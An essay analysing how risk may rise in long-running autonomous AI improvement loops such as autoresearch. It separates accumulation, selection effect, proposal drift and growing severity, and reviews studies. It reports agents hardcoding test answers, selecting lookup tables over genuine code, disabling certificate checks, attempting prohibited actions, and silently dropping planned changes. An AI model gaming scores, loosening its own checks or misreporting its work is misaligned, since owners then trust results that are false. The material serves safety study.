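# Gradual escalation of risk in long-running autonomous improvement loops

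## What an improvement loop is and why its risk might grow

An improvement loop repeatedly proposes a change to a piece of work, measures the result as a number, and keeps the change if the number gets better. The work may be a computer program, a recipe for training a neural network, or the tools and instructions that another AI system runs on. Programmers have long built loops that make random edits or try settings from a list. In newer loops, the changes come from an AI agent, which is a large language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. These loops often run for hundreds of rounds with nobody watching.

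One worry about such runs is that they become riskier the longer they go on. Early in a run, there are many genuine improvements to find. Later there may be few, and the changes that still improve the metric could be ones that disable a safeguard or exploit flaws in the measurement. This worry combines several claims, which need to be separated before they can be tested against evidence.

### A night of autoresearch

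The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026) gave the pattern its best-known form that March in *autoresearch*. An agent gets a small language-model training program and one graphics processor, and runs experiments while the owner sleeps. The project has three main files. `prepare.py` prepares the data and contains the evaluation code, and the agent must not change it. `train.py` contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop, all of which the agent may rewrite. `program.md` contains the owner's instructions in plain English.

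A round goes like this:

1. The agent looks at the current script and the results so far, picks an idea (a smaller batch, say, or a different schedule for weight decay) and edits `train.py`.
2. It runs the script, which trains a small model for five minutes.
3. The evaluation code measures how well the new model predicts a fixed body of text that it did not train on.
4. If the result beats the old one, the edited script becomes the new starting point. Otherwise the agent restores the previous version.
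5. The agent goes back to the first step.

That makes about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 a night. Each edit is a proposal, whether or not the loop keeps it.

The number in step 3 is the score, which in autoresearch is "validation bits per byte". According to Low's notes on the code, the evaluation converts the model's prediction error over the whole text to bits and divides by the text's length in bytes. Dividing by bytes keeps the score independent of how a model's vocabulary splits the text. Fewer bits are better, so in autoresearch "raising the score" means lowering this number.

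Karpathy tried the loop on training code that was already well tuned. Over two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes, Fortune (2026) reported, and the same changes made a larger model train 11% faster. Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* lists some of the problems the agent found that Karpathy had missed. The attention mechanism lacked a scaling factor, which left the model's attention too diffuse, and one set of parameters had no regularization. The company Prime Intellect later scaled the same loop to 10,000 trials, according to Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement*.

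He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, write the procedure down formally. Their loop has a training pipeline $\mathcal{P}$, a proposer $\pi$ (the language model), an executor that runs the code, and an acceptance rule. At round $t$ the proposer reads the current pipeline $\mathcal{P}_t$ and a summary $h_t$ of the run so far, and writes a patch $\rho_t$. The executor runs the patched pipeline and returns its score $m$. The loop typically keeps the patch if

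$$m(\mathcal{P}_t \oplus \rho_t) - m(\mathcal{P}_t) > \epsilon,$$

where $\oplus$ means "with the patch applied" and $\epsilon$ is a small threshold that allows for noise, since two runs of identical code can give slightly different results. The acceptance rule reads $m$ and nothing else. The proposer, on the other hand, reads the history. Both facts matter for the argument below.

### The score and the goal behind it

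The score in a loop measures only part of what its owner wants. In Karpathy's case, the goal is roughly to find better ways to train language models, while the score is the prediction error of one small model after five minutes of training on one machine. The two usually agree, but a change that speeds up learning in the first five minutes and harms it over the next five hours would improve the score and be useless to anyone training for longer. Testing the 20 changes on a larger model was a way to check for this problem.

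Such a check is a held-out evaluation if the agent never sees it. Autoresearch's validation text is held out from the *model*, which never trains on it, but not from the *loop*, which uses it in every round. Over a few hundred rounds, the script can become fitted to the quirks of that text. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines its research tasks with two evaluators: a development score that the agent may use as often as it likes, and a test score that must not guide the exploration. The standard used by He and colleagues is stricter still. In one version of their loop, a safeguard reads a separate "audit" score every ten rounds and can undo recent changes. Because the audit can influence the run, they don't call it fully held out. Their headline results rest on a "blind" score that no part of the loop ever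 reads.

How far the score diverges from the held-out evaluation should be measured case by case. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) begin by observing that machine-learning researchers have reused the same benchmarks for years with surprisingly little overfitting, although theory allows for a great deal.

Reward hacking means raising the score without serving the intended goal. A mild case appeared early in autoresearch, when one run ended by keeping a change of the random seed from 42 to 137. The seed only sets the random numbers that training starts from, so a lucky seed improves the score without revealing anything about how to train better. In a later session, seed 137 brought no gain. This kind of reward hacking doesn't require an intention to cheat, because the loop's rule was to keep changes that improved the score.

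Other cases are harder to attribute to luck. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of loop on a production task that uses a noisy transcript to identify which verses of the Quran a person recited. In each of three runs, OpenAI's agent Codex wrote between 19 and 41 verse numbers into its program as answers to individual test recordings. Anthropic's Claude Code, with the same instructions and budget, did not write any answers into its program.

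A constraint is a limit that a change must respect. Autoresearch has several: `prepare.py` must stay unchanged, training runs for five minutes, it uses one processor, and only a few small outside packages are allowed. "Do not modify" in a project description is only a request. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a firmer constraint, in which an external evaluator takes all scores from outside the files that the agents may edit, so a script can't improve its result by printing a better score or reporting a false running time.

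A plateau is a stretch of a run when new proposals seldom raise the score. Karpathy got 20 useful changes from 700 experiments, an average of one every 35 experiments, or more than two hours of work for each change. Gains do not arrive evenly, so some of the gaps must have been longer. Askarbekuly and colleagues told their agents to stop after about 15 experiments without a gain. A loop with no such rule keeps working through the plateau, and the concern about long runs is mostly about what the loop does during that time.

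### Three ways to search

Loops also differ in which version of the work the next change starts from. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares three common strategies on 30 programming tasks that range from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. It represents each version of the program as a point in a tree, connected by edits to the versions made from it.

The simplest strategy is a single chain, in which each version is an edit of the one before and the owner gets the last one. Later edits can spoil a good version before it reaches the owner, but they can also fix a bad one.

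Autoresearch also follows a single chain, but it keeps the best-scoring version so far. A reward hack therefore stays in place, just as a real improvement does, until a later version scores higher.

The remaining strategy is tree search, which Zhao and colleagues represent with a program called AIDE. At each step, AIDE selects the most promising version anywhere in the tree and has the agent draft something new, fix a fault or improve the existing code. It can abandon a dead end and return to an older branch. It also compares more candidates, using their scores. On one task, writing a C compiler, Codex under AIDE produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. In the same run, it also produced a 2,900-line table that matched the visible test programs to precomputed answers. AIDE selected the table, which passed 97% of the visible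 tests and none of the held-out ones.

How a system searches for new versions and how it decides which ones to keep are separate design choices. Jin and colleagues' system, Arbor, also searches a tree, but it promotes a version to "current best" only if that version improves on a held-out evaluation as well.

### The argument that risk rises

Set out in full, the worry has five premises.

1. As a run goes on, genuine improvements become harder to find.
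2. The loop goes on proposing changes anyway, and keeps whatever scores higher.
3. Among the changes that still raise the score, a growing share do so by exploiting gaps in the score or by loosening constraints.
4. An agent that keeps failing becomes readier to propose changes of that kind.
5. Kept changes persist, and some of them weaken the checks on later ones.

Therefore the risk rises with the length of the run. (Whether "risk" means the chance that the next change is a bad one, or the number of bad changes by morning, the conclusion leaves open.)

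The premises do not form a single chain in which each link needs the one before. The first three already yield a version of the conclusion, and they concern any search at all, including one that makes random edits and has no model of anything. Some invented numbers show how. Suppose that early in a run, out of every 100 proposals, ten raise the score genuinely and one raises it by a hack. The loop keeps eleven changes, and one in eleven is bad. Now suppose that later on only one proposal in 100 is a genuine gain, while hacks turn up as often as before. The loop keeps two changes, and one of the two is bad. The source of the proposals has not altered in any way. In general, if a proposal is a genuine gain with probability $g$ and a score-raising hack with probability $x$, the bad share of what the loop keeps is

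$$\frac{x}{g + x},$$

which grows as $g$ shrinks, provided that $x$ does not shrink just as fast. That proviso is what premise 3 adds to the first two. Hacks might run out too, and if they ran out sooner than genuine gains the share would fall.

The first three premises apply to any search, but the possible hacks depend on what the searcher can change. A conventional tuning program that picks learning rates from a list can find a value that happens to suit the validation text, but it cannot rewrite the timer. An agent with free use of a file system might be able to, so "loosening constraints" in premise 3 covers more actions when an agent does the searching.

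Premise 4 applies only to agents built on language models. A program that makes random edits draws every proposal from the same distribution, however many have failed. Some older search methods do adapt, for instance by taking larger steps when small ones fail, but that is different from becoming more ready to break a rule. A language model reads the history $h_t$ before it writes each patch. If that history is a long list of failed ideas, the model may propose things it would not have proposed at the start, even though the model itself has not changed. Premise 4 is that this raises $x$ in the formula. The claim is about behaviour and does not depend on whether anything like frustration causes it.

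Premise 5 combines two claims, and the first applies to more loops than the second. Kept changes persist in any loop that builds on its own results, so round 400 starts from everything that survived the first 399. Those changes can weaken later checks only if the loop's edits can affect the checks or the agent that makes the next proposal. Autoresearch as Karpathy designed it mostly rules this out, because the evaluation code is off limits and the agent stays the same throughout while only the training script changes. Schmid calls this kind of loop iteration and reserves "self-improvement" for loops that alter the system doing the work.

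Checks are more vulnerable in loops of that second sort. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides the improvement cycle into diagnosing a weakness, proposing a change, evaluating it and putting it in place. It warns that earlier safety checks can stop being valid when a system may also revise these stages. The survey also describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both another agent and its own procedure for making improvements. Some tasks in a deliberately poisoned benchmark used security certificates that no outside authority had vouched for. The rewriting agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate verification. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement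 on a clean benchmark.

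## Four meanings of rising risk

Two people can both accept the argument's conclusion, that risk rises with the length of the run, and mean different things by it. One may mean only that more rounds give more chances for an accident, while the other may mean that the agent becomes more reckless, and these claims predict different data.

Some of the trouble comes from the word "risk". Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists five technical uses of it, including the probability of an unwanted event and the harm to expect on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the expected-harm sense to a 1975 study of reactor safety and calls it the standard technical meaning in many disciplines. The definition in NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards agency, likewise combines an event's probability with the size of its consequences. *CASEL* (2026), a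 paper on AI agents that use software tools, writes the expected harm of one action as $p_t c_t$. Here $p_t$ is the probability that the action at step $t$ is wrong, and $c_t$ is the consequence if it is. Over a run of $T$ steps the total is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\, c_t .$$

For an improvement loop, let $p_t$ be the chance that round $t$ adds a bad change to the work, meaning a reward hack or a change that loosens a constraint. The sum can grow because it has more terms, because $p_t$ rises or because $c_t$ rises. The quality of what the loop keeps can also get worse while the sum grows no faster than before. So "the loop gets riskier" has four meanings:

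- *Accumulation*: total risk grows because the loop takes many steps, even if each step is as risky as the first.
- *Selection effect*: bad changes make up a larger share of those the loop keeps, though the agent proposes them no more often than before.
- *Proposal drift*: what the agent proposes changes over the run, towards riskier changes.
- *Growing severity*: bad changes are no more frequent, but each can do more harm.

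A single run can show several of these at once.

### Accumulation

Suppose every step has a 0.5% chance of a harmful change, whatever happened before. The chance of getting through $T$ steps without one is $0.995^T$, so the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.995^T$. That chance rises to 39% after 100 steps, about one night of autoresearch, and 99% after 1,000, even though the risk at each step stays the same.

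Doubling the length of a run less than doubles this chance. Going from 100 steps to 200 raises it from 39% to 63%, while the expected *number* of harmful changes doubles from 0.5 to 1. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) mistakenly states that the chance grows "super-linearly" when the risk per step is small.

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) shows that the chance of at least one violation approaches 100% over a long run if the chance at each opportunity stays above some fixed positive floor. If the 0.5% chance per step instead fell steadily, halving every 100 steps, the chance of at least one violation would level off just above 50%. A run can also end before a violation occurs. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) models each attempt by an agent as a competition between possible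 endings, such as finishing the task, stopping safely or escaping the limits its operator set. With a 0.5% chance of escape per step and an equal chance of a safe stop, the chance of escape is 32% by step 100 and can never pass 50%.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which damage accumulates at a steady rate. A benchmark has ten tasks and a time limit. The starting program solves all ten tasks, but too slowly for any to count. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task and breaks its solution to another. After five updates, the score has risen from zero to five, while the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed has fallen from ten to five. The fifth update is no worse than the first, and the source of the updates has not changed.

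Accumulation depends only on the number of rounds, so ten independent runs of 100 rounds have the same 99% chance of at least one harmful change as one run of 1,000. If one long run does more damage than ten short ones with the same total number of rounds, accumulation can't be the whole explanation.

Whether a risk figure includes accumulation depends on how the individual risks are combined. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) rates the skills, or stored routines, that an agent picks up over time, using two formulas. The first gives the chance that at least one skill causes a violation, and the second averages the skills' risks, weighted by how often the agent uses each skill. An agent with 1,000 skills, each with a 0.5% chance of causing a violation, would score 99% on the first formula and 0.5% on the second.

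### The selection effect

In the invented example given with the five premises, exploits (changes that raise the score by reward hacking) rose from 9% of kept changes to 50% only because genuine gains fell from ten per 100 proposals to one.

The number of exploits per round has stayed the same, so expected harm per round has not risen. But each genuine improvement now takes more proposals. Early on, finding ten genuine gains takes 100 proposals and brings one exploit. Later, it takes 1,000 proposals and brings ten exploits. An owner who runs the loop for a fixed number of nights won't necessarily see more damage per night, but one who runs it until it has found 20 improvements will see more damage in total. A reviewer who picks a kept change at random also has more reason to distrust it.

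Medical statisticians know this arithmetic well. Ioannidis, in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, asks how likely a statistically significant result is to be true. Let $R$ be the ratio of true to false hypotheses that a field tests, $\alpha$ the chance that a false one passes the test, and $\beta$ the chance that a true one fails it. The probability that a positive finding is true is

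$$\frac{(1-\beta)R}{R - \beta R + \alpha}.$$

With $\beta = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, lowering $R$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the false share from 9% to 50%, the same figures as in the loop. Cook (2008) points out in *Probability that a study result is true* that if $R$ is smaller than $\alpha$, most positive findings are false, however large the studies. This holds even when the researchers are honest and careful. The lucky random seed in autoresearch is a false positive of this kind.

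One autoresearch run that Karpathy posted, reproduced in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, kept 15 improvements from 83 experiments, or 18%. The later two-day run found 20 useful changes in 700, or 3%. If one proposal in 100 had been an exploit that the loop kept in both runs, exploits would have made up about 6% of the kept changes in the shorter run and 35% in the longer one. The one-in-100 rate is invented and the runs differed in more than length, but the fall in the success rate is enough to produce most of an alarming rise in the share of exploits.

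### Proposal drift and its two causes

To see drift, someone has to look at every proposal, including those the loop rejected. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, reports an audit of 20 tasks in which 15 had at least one run where the agent attempted an exploit. No exploit earned any reward, so a log of only successful exploits would have missed all of these attempts.

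Bouke writes the chance of an escape at attempt $t$ as the product $e_t = a_t b_t$, where $a_t$ is the chance that the agent tries something out of bounds and $b_t$ is the chance that the environment lets it through. In one experiment that Bouke cites, agents attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3. If successes rise during a run, the agent may be trying more often, which is proposal drift, or the environment may be letting more of the same attempts through.

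Drift can happen without any change in the agent's willingness to take risks. Imagine an agent that always tries the most conventional idea it has not tried yet. In the first hour it adjusts learning rates and batch sizes. By the third night it has used those up, and it proposes removing a layer or rewriting the optimizer. Its rule for choosing has not changed, but the remaining options are stranger on average.

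The other possible cause is that the agent has become more willing to take risks. Given the same options, it now picks a risky one that it would have passed over at the start. The extended version of Ioannidis's model that Cook sets out has a separate term for something similar, the proportion $u$ of would-be negative results that come out positive through bias. With good ideas as common as before ($R$ still at 0.1), a bias of 5% raises the false share from 9% to 37%.

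A record of proposals isn't enough to distinguish used-up options from changed willingness, because both make late proposals look riskier, but an experiment could distinguish them. Pu and colleagues, whose survey covers systems that rewrite their own improvement procedure, recommend "paired continuations", in which the old procedure and the new one run onward from comparable starting points with equal budgets. The same design would work here. An experimenter could continue the run twice from round 400 with the same code, giving one copy of the agent the full history of failures and the other only a neutral list of ideas already covered. Both copies have the same options left, so if the one that read about the failures cheats more, the history has changed its willingness to cheat.

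Another approach is to test agents from different points in a process on tasks outside it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) did this with successive versions of an agent that rewrote its own supporting software, and reward hacking fell from earlier versions to later ones. Even a good experiment leaves some ambiguity. Bouke warns that the attempt rate depends on the agent and also on what the environment offers and what it has already blocked.

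### Growing severity

A bad change can become more harmful while its probability stays the same. Suppose a loop tunes a program on a test machine for a month, and then its owner starts sending every kept version straight to 1,000 customers. The chance of a bad change is still 0.5% per step, but a bug that used to spoil an experiment now reaches all the customers.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* borrows its terms for expected harm from bank regulation. It defines expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius", the number of records, accounts, systems or dollars within the action's reach. It treats recovery as a further factor, equal to the chance that someone notices the harm times the chance that they can then repair it. In an improvement loop, recovery can get harder with time even if permissions never change. A change from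 last night is easy to undo, but undoing one from round 40 may also mean losing 300 later rounds that built on it.

Showing that severity is growing requires data on the harm per bad change in each round, or at least a record of what the loop's code could reach at each point. An easy additional check is to apply a harmful proposal from round 400 to the code and permissions of round 1. If it does much less damage there, the code and permissions have changed in ways that increase the harm, and the proposal itself may be no worse than earlier ones.

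### What the totals hide

Each meaning, taken alone, leaves a different pattern in a complete log.

| | Bad proposals per 100 | Bad share of kept changes | Harm per bad change | Total harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | same | same | same | rises |
| Selection effect | same | rises | same | rises |
| Proposal drift | rises | rises | same | rises |
| Growing severity | same | same | rises | rises |

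Total harm rises in every row, so a rising total can't show which of the four meanings applies. An early version of the SpecBench study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, illustrates this problem. Agents optimized small programs for graphics processors and saw only how fast each program ran in isolation. The researchers also measured whether the program sped up a full training job. The share of tasks where the program ran faster in isolation but didn't speed up the training job rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100.

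This rise may mean the loop is getting riskier, but the percentages are per task, not per proposal, and each task gets more tries as the run goes on. A constant chance per step that produced 26.4% by step 10 would produce 95% by step 100, so the rise doesn't require later steps to be riskier than early ones. (The actual figure need not be exactly 95%, because tasks differ in how easy they are to exploit and a genuine gain can replace a hack.) Zhao and colleagues suggest that early steps use up most of the legitimate gains and that later search increasingly selects exploits. This explanation, which is close to the selection effect, could be right, but the published percentages also fit accumulation and drift.

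Better records are rare. Bouke audited 102 evaluations of agent safety and found that only 26 released any step-by-step records. Only 23 distinguished, at least partly, between attempts that the environment blocked and attempts that took effect. None reported every quantity that Bouke's model requires.

### Novelty, failure and harm

"Risky" also has looser uses that the four definitions leave out. A *novel* change is unlike what the loop has tried before. A change that is *likely to fail* will probably crash or leave the score no better. A *harmful* change does damage if it goes through. In an improvement loop, a change can have any one of these properties without the others, though people often expect them to go together.

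Failure is the easiest of the four meanings to separate from harm, because the loop discards failures. In autoresearch, a failure usually wastes five minutes of computing. The loop keeps a reward hack only if it improves the score, so if proposals of every kind fail more often late in a run, the loop keeps fewer bad changes per night. A failed experiment can still do damage while it runs, for instance by deleting files or contacting an outside system.

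In research on long tasks, "hazard" usually means the chance of failing at the task, so the findings below do not measure harm. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found a similar pattern, with success shrinking by a fixed proportion per step, in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. By February 2026 Ord had changed position. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the chance of failure falls as a task proceeds.

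The dispute involves a statistical problem that also applies to harm, which is that the average risk per step can fall even if no run becomes safer. Suppose half of all runs have a 10% chance of going wrong at each step and the other half have a 1% chance. The average is 5.5% at the first step. After 20 steps, most of the dangerous runs have gone wrong and dropped out, so the average among the remaining runs is 2.2%. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that pooled success curves like those Hamilton analysed cannot rule out a rising hazard within each task.

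Repeating the same tasks helps test whether the hazard is rising. If the hazard is constant, succeeding on both of two runs of a 30-minute task is exactly as likely as succeeding once on a 60-minute task. If two successes are more likely, the hazard may be rising. An earlier data release from METR, an organization that tests AI agents, fits a rising hazard for five leading models, but it also fits the possibility that human completion time is a poor measure of the tasks' difficulty. Results from a later release depend on how METR obtained the human times. For improvement loops, it is better to repeat the same run many times from the same start and compare results by round than to pool whatever runs exist.

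### Four awkward cases

An exploit found at step 3 is evidence that the loop is risky, but not that it gets riskier over time. It makes a count of new exploits trend downwards, while a count of versions that *contain* an exploit jumps at step 3 and may stay high for the rest of the run. The exploit can also cause a selection effect later, because its inflated score is hard for legitimate solutions to beat. This is how the genuine compiler in SpecBench lost to the lookup table.

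A bold rewrite that the owner can easily undo is novel and likely to fail, but it carries little risk in the sense used here. If most late proposals are of this kind, the loop is making bolder changes without becoming more dangerous. *CASEL* treats reversibility as a separate category from the chance and size of a mistake. However, restoring a file doesn't reverse everything. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* counts a run as unsafe once a prohibited action has occurred, even if someone later repairs the environment. This is surely the right rule for an action such as sending private data to a stranger.

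The reverse case is a small edit, perhaps one line long, that removes a safety check. It may be very unlikely to crash anything, and a risk measure based on the size or strangeness of edits would rank it near the bottom. It can also do no damage at first but make later mistakes more harmful, so its effect may appear in the log as growing severity many rounds later.

A change that is harmless alone but harmful together with an earlier one is the hardest to place. For example, the agent might make the script save all its settings, including passwords, to a log file in round 40, then make it publish its logs in round 300. A reviewer could reasonably approve either edit in isolation. *AgentHazard* (2026) contains 2,653 test cases of this kind, in which each step looks plausible and the harm often becomes apparent only over the whole sequence. The definition of growing severity fits such changes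 best, since the round-300 edit would have exposed no passwords in round 1. The number of possible clashes also grows faster than the number of changes. Twenty kept changes form 190 pairs, and 40 form 780. If every pair has the same small chance of a harmful interaction, each new change is riskier than the one before, even if the agent keeps proposing the same kinds of changes.

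## Do the easy improvements run out?

The argument assumes that genuine improvements become harder to find as a run goes on. Published logs mostly support this. But runs stall for several reasons, and not all of them make the next kept change more likely to be bad.

### The usual shape of a run

In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) analysed public logs from AutoSOTA, a system that takes the code behind published machine-learning papers and tries to beat their results. In the first two rounds, 70% of proposals raised the score, compared with 43% from the sixth round on. The average gain from a successful proposal fell much further, from 3.6% to 0.3%, so a late proposal yielded, on average, roughly a twentieth as much improvement as an early one.

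The selection effect depends on how often proposals succeed, which changed only moderately here. If one proposal in 100 had been an exploit throughout, exploits would have risen from 1.4% of kept changes to 2.3%. The decline in the size of gains has a different consequence, because a 0.3% improvement is much easier to confuse with random variation than a 3.6% one.

Other loops succeed less often. Garry's List mentions a larger run by Karpathy that kept 29 changes from 276 experiments, and one run of AIDE², a system that rewrites a research agent's supporting software, kept 7 of 99. *Infinity Machine* (Santhanalakshmi Ganesan, 2026) records 104 proposals on 14 problems, many of them open problems in mathematics and quantum computing. Each proposal came from an agent that could write and run its own search code for up to an hour. Thirty-nine proposals beat the version they started from, 58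 matched it, two were worse and five produced nothing valid. On six of the problems, 16 of 47 proposals set a new best, always in the first or second round of a session. But sessions were short, and the operator updated the agents' notes between them, so this pattern is weak evidence about what would happen in round 400. On a later chip-design task, a third-round proposal cut energy use by almost a third.

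Much longer runs can keep improving. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in as few steps as possible. According to Prime Intellect's leaderboard, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, the best run, by Claude Fable 5, needed 3,010 steps after one day and 2,726 after almost nine. The leaderboard's percentages imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps. Fable 5 therefore saved about 280 steps on the first day and took more than a week to save another 280 or so.

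Returns can diminish steeply. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) found that progress over 10,000 agent-run experiments followed a power law with an exponent of 0.11. If the exponent describes how the remaining gap to the best possible score shrinks, halving that gap takes more than 500 times as many experiments.

### Why runs stall

Sometimes no higher score exists. *When Self-Improvement Saturates* (Bob, 2026), written by an AI agent, describes a loop that reached a perfect score on a programming benchmark and then ran for 11 more days, making 35 attempts without an improvement. This wasted computing time, but it was safe in one respect, because a reward hack can't raise a perfect score either, so the score gave no basis for keeping one.

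A score can also reach its maximum while the work could still improve. In Santhanalakshmi Ganesan's chip-design task, the scale originally ended at 289 femtojoules per operation. The first two agents both passed that mark in their first run, and a later agent returned the design unchanged despite instructions to rewrite it aggressively. After the operator extended the scale, the next session reduced the energy to 128.8 femtojoules per operation.

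In other cases, better solutions exist and the loop is searching in the wrong place. One of the *Infinity Machine* problems was to find a shallower quantum circuit for preparing a particular error-correcting state. In the first session, all four agents returned the circuit they had started with. In the second, an agent changed the quantity that its search program minimized, and the program beat the published record within about a minute. Someone reading only the first session's log would have had reason to think that nothing was left to find. On another problem, about 35,000 restarts all led back to the known record. That record may be the best possible, or the agents may all have searched in the same way, and a reader can't tell which from the log.

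Human progress on the speedrun also suggests that agents run out of ideas while improvements remain. METR (2026) studied a version of the contest scored by training time, and estimated that human contributors need about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement. The work required seems to have stayed roughly level since January 2025, which surprised METR. The figure is rough because it relies on two interviews and a language model's estimates of how long each contribution took. METR's explanation for the difference between agents and humans is that agents can find only certain types of improvement. They do well on a small budget, but once they have used up those types, they fall behind people who can find others.

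Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) fits this explanation. Codex and Claude Code ran about 10,000 experiments and set new records, but neither agent could improve on the baseline when the rules required every idea to be new. They needed ideas from human contributors. One such idea ended up in both agents' best results, and Claude found it mainly because the researchers restarted Claude, which made it check for new submissions.

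A run can also stall because the remaining gains are smaller than the noise in the score. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress in METR's logs, but when METR measured their final programs again, it found no improvement over the starting point. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made gains that held up under the same check. A loop that keeps the best of many noisy results will record "improvements" even if nothing has improved, so a plateau can look like slow progress.

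An autoresearch user at The New Guard left an agent running overnight on a laptop and found that about 60 experiments scored within 0.005 of the baseline. The agent then changed only the random seed and found that this could move the score by 0.005. It later kept a change that improved the score by 0.003. At experiment 81 of 94, it narrowed the model's attention window, which the user calls the breakthrough of the project. Yet the final score beat the best from an earlier session by only 0.0016, which is well within the noise.

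Finally, the loop may be broken. An O'Reilly article describes a run in which experiments 30 to 38 produced nothing worth keeping. The author eventually discovered that a code-formatting tool was changing one of the learning rates each time the agent saved the file. The agent had no way of noticing this and kept proposing ideas.

### Three days on one problem

In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 hours to improve published scientific models, then extended the time to three days on two tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex each working on both. To prevent stagnation, the researchers also gave the agents instructions with an hourly checklist, which included a question about whether they were just adjusting settings.

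The first task was to predict the state of a large electricity grid. Claude tried several model designs in the first 12 hours, then spent the remaining 60 tuning learning rates. It ended with an error 88% below the baseline. Codex spent about a day on similar work before it found a much better method, in which the neural network makes a first guess and a conventional equation solver refines it. This cut the error by 99.5%.

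That idea is close to a shortcut that the researchers had tried to rule out. On the original, smaller grids, an agent could get a near-perfect score just by calling an exact solver, so they enlarged the grid and penalized slow answers. Codex's program used at most four solver steps per case, while the standard method allows 50. Zhong and colleagues count it as a genuine breakthrough, and they are probably right. But a reviewer who saw only that the score had jumped after a day of modest gains would have had good reason to suspect a hack.

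On the second task, carbon forecasting, Claude made one real improvement in three days. It cut the error by 12% on the validation data it could see and by 8.8% on the held-out test. Codex made no progress for nearly 40 hours. It then trained 80 to 100 different models and blended their predictions, choosing from 1,449 candidates. The validation error fell by 37%, but the held-out error rose to 25% above the baseline. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the blending, although they label the held-out figure in their results table as a single model's. Either way, the program was worse after the agent's extra 60 hours than it was at the start.

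Four runs are too few to show how often each of these outcomes happens. Claude found the key reformulation in only two of four 12-hour runs on the original grid task. The timing of a big idea seems to depend partly on luck, so in some runs that look exhausted at hour 40, Claude may just not have found one yet.

### The confidence cliff

A loop could also waste more experiments late in a run because the agent gets worse at choosing them. Ji and Ding tested this with 366 pairs of proposed changes from the AutoSOTA logs. In most pairs, both changes started from the same version of the program, but only one had raised the score. They asked a language model to pick the better change without seeing the results. They asked about each pair twice, reversing the order of the changes, and counted only consistent answers.

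Early in a run, the model's consistent answers were right 82.8% of the time. After three or more successful changes to the program, this fell to 56.9%, not much better than chance. Meanwhile, the share of pairs it answered consistently rose from 76% to 85%. Ji and Ding call this combination the confidence cliff.

They warn that late decisions may be harder for other reasons, since changes weren't randomly assigned to early or late positions. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because late accuracy recovered to 83.5% when the model was also shown a short list of similar past attempts and whether each had worked. On the late pairs that it answered consistently both with and without the list, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 82.5%.

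The same method helped in live loops of 100 experiments. In each round, the agent proposed five ideas, compared them using this memory, and ran only the one it judged best. After experiment 50, it cut a forecasting model's error by a further 17.7 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for an ordinary loop. On image classification, it gained 0.7 points, compared with 0.3 for the ordinary loop. The ordinary loops had slowed down while there was still plenty left to improve.

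The cliff is a loss of judgement, not a growing willingness to cheat, and it mainly wastes computing time. Better judgement doesn't make a loop safer by itself. The test counts any change that raises the score as a success, so a model that does well on it may be equally good at picking out exploits.

### What late proposals contain

In most published logs, agents narrow their search over time, unlike the hypothetical agent in the section on proposal drift, which uses up conventional ideas and moves on to strange ones. Zhong and colleagues found that agents started with varied ideas, but an agent might discover in the first hour that a particular activation function (the formula that a network's units apply to their inputs) helped, then spend the rest of the run tuning seeds and learning rates around it. Claude's average improvement in the 12-hour runs rose from 10.4% to 20.1% when the researchers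 added the instructions against stagnation, so prompting could reduce at least some of this narrowing.

Autoresearch users report similar behaviour. Sundial's *Run Karpathy's auto research continuously to optimize a model* (2026) is a journal of more than 35 sessions, in which the score improved from 1.1186 to 1.0387. Almost 90% of that gain came in the first two sessions, from a higher learning rate and smaller batches. In late entries, the changes are tiny parameter adjustments and a new random seed, and variation between graphics processors explains most of the differences in score. At The New Guard, the agent twice planned a complicated change to the model and then switched to safer adjustments without telling the user.

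Prime Intellect published its agents' working notes. After 43 hours, Claude had tried three settings for one part of the training schedule, and all had failed. It soon declared "every marginal lever exhausted", tried a new seed that it described as a lottery, and stopped to wait for instructions. Codex didn't stop, but sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings.

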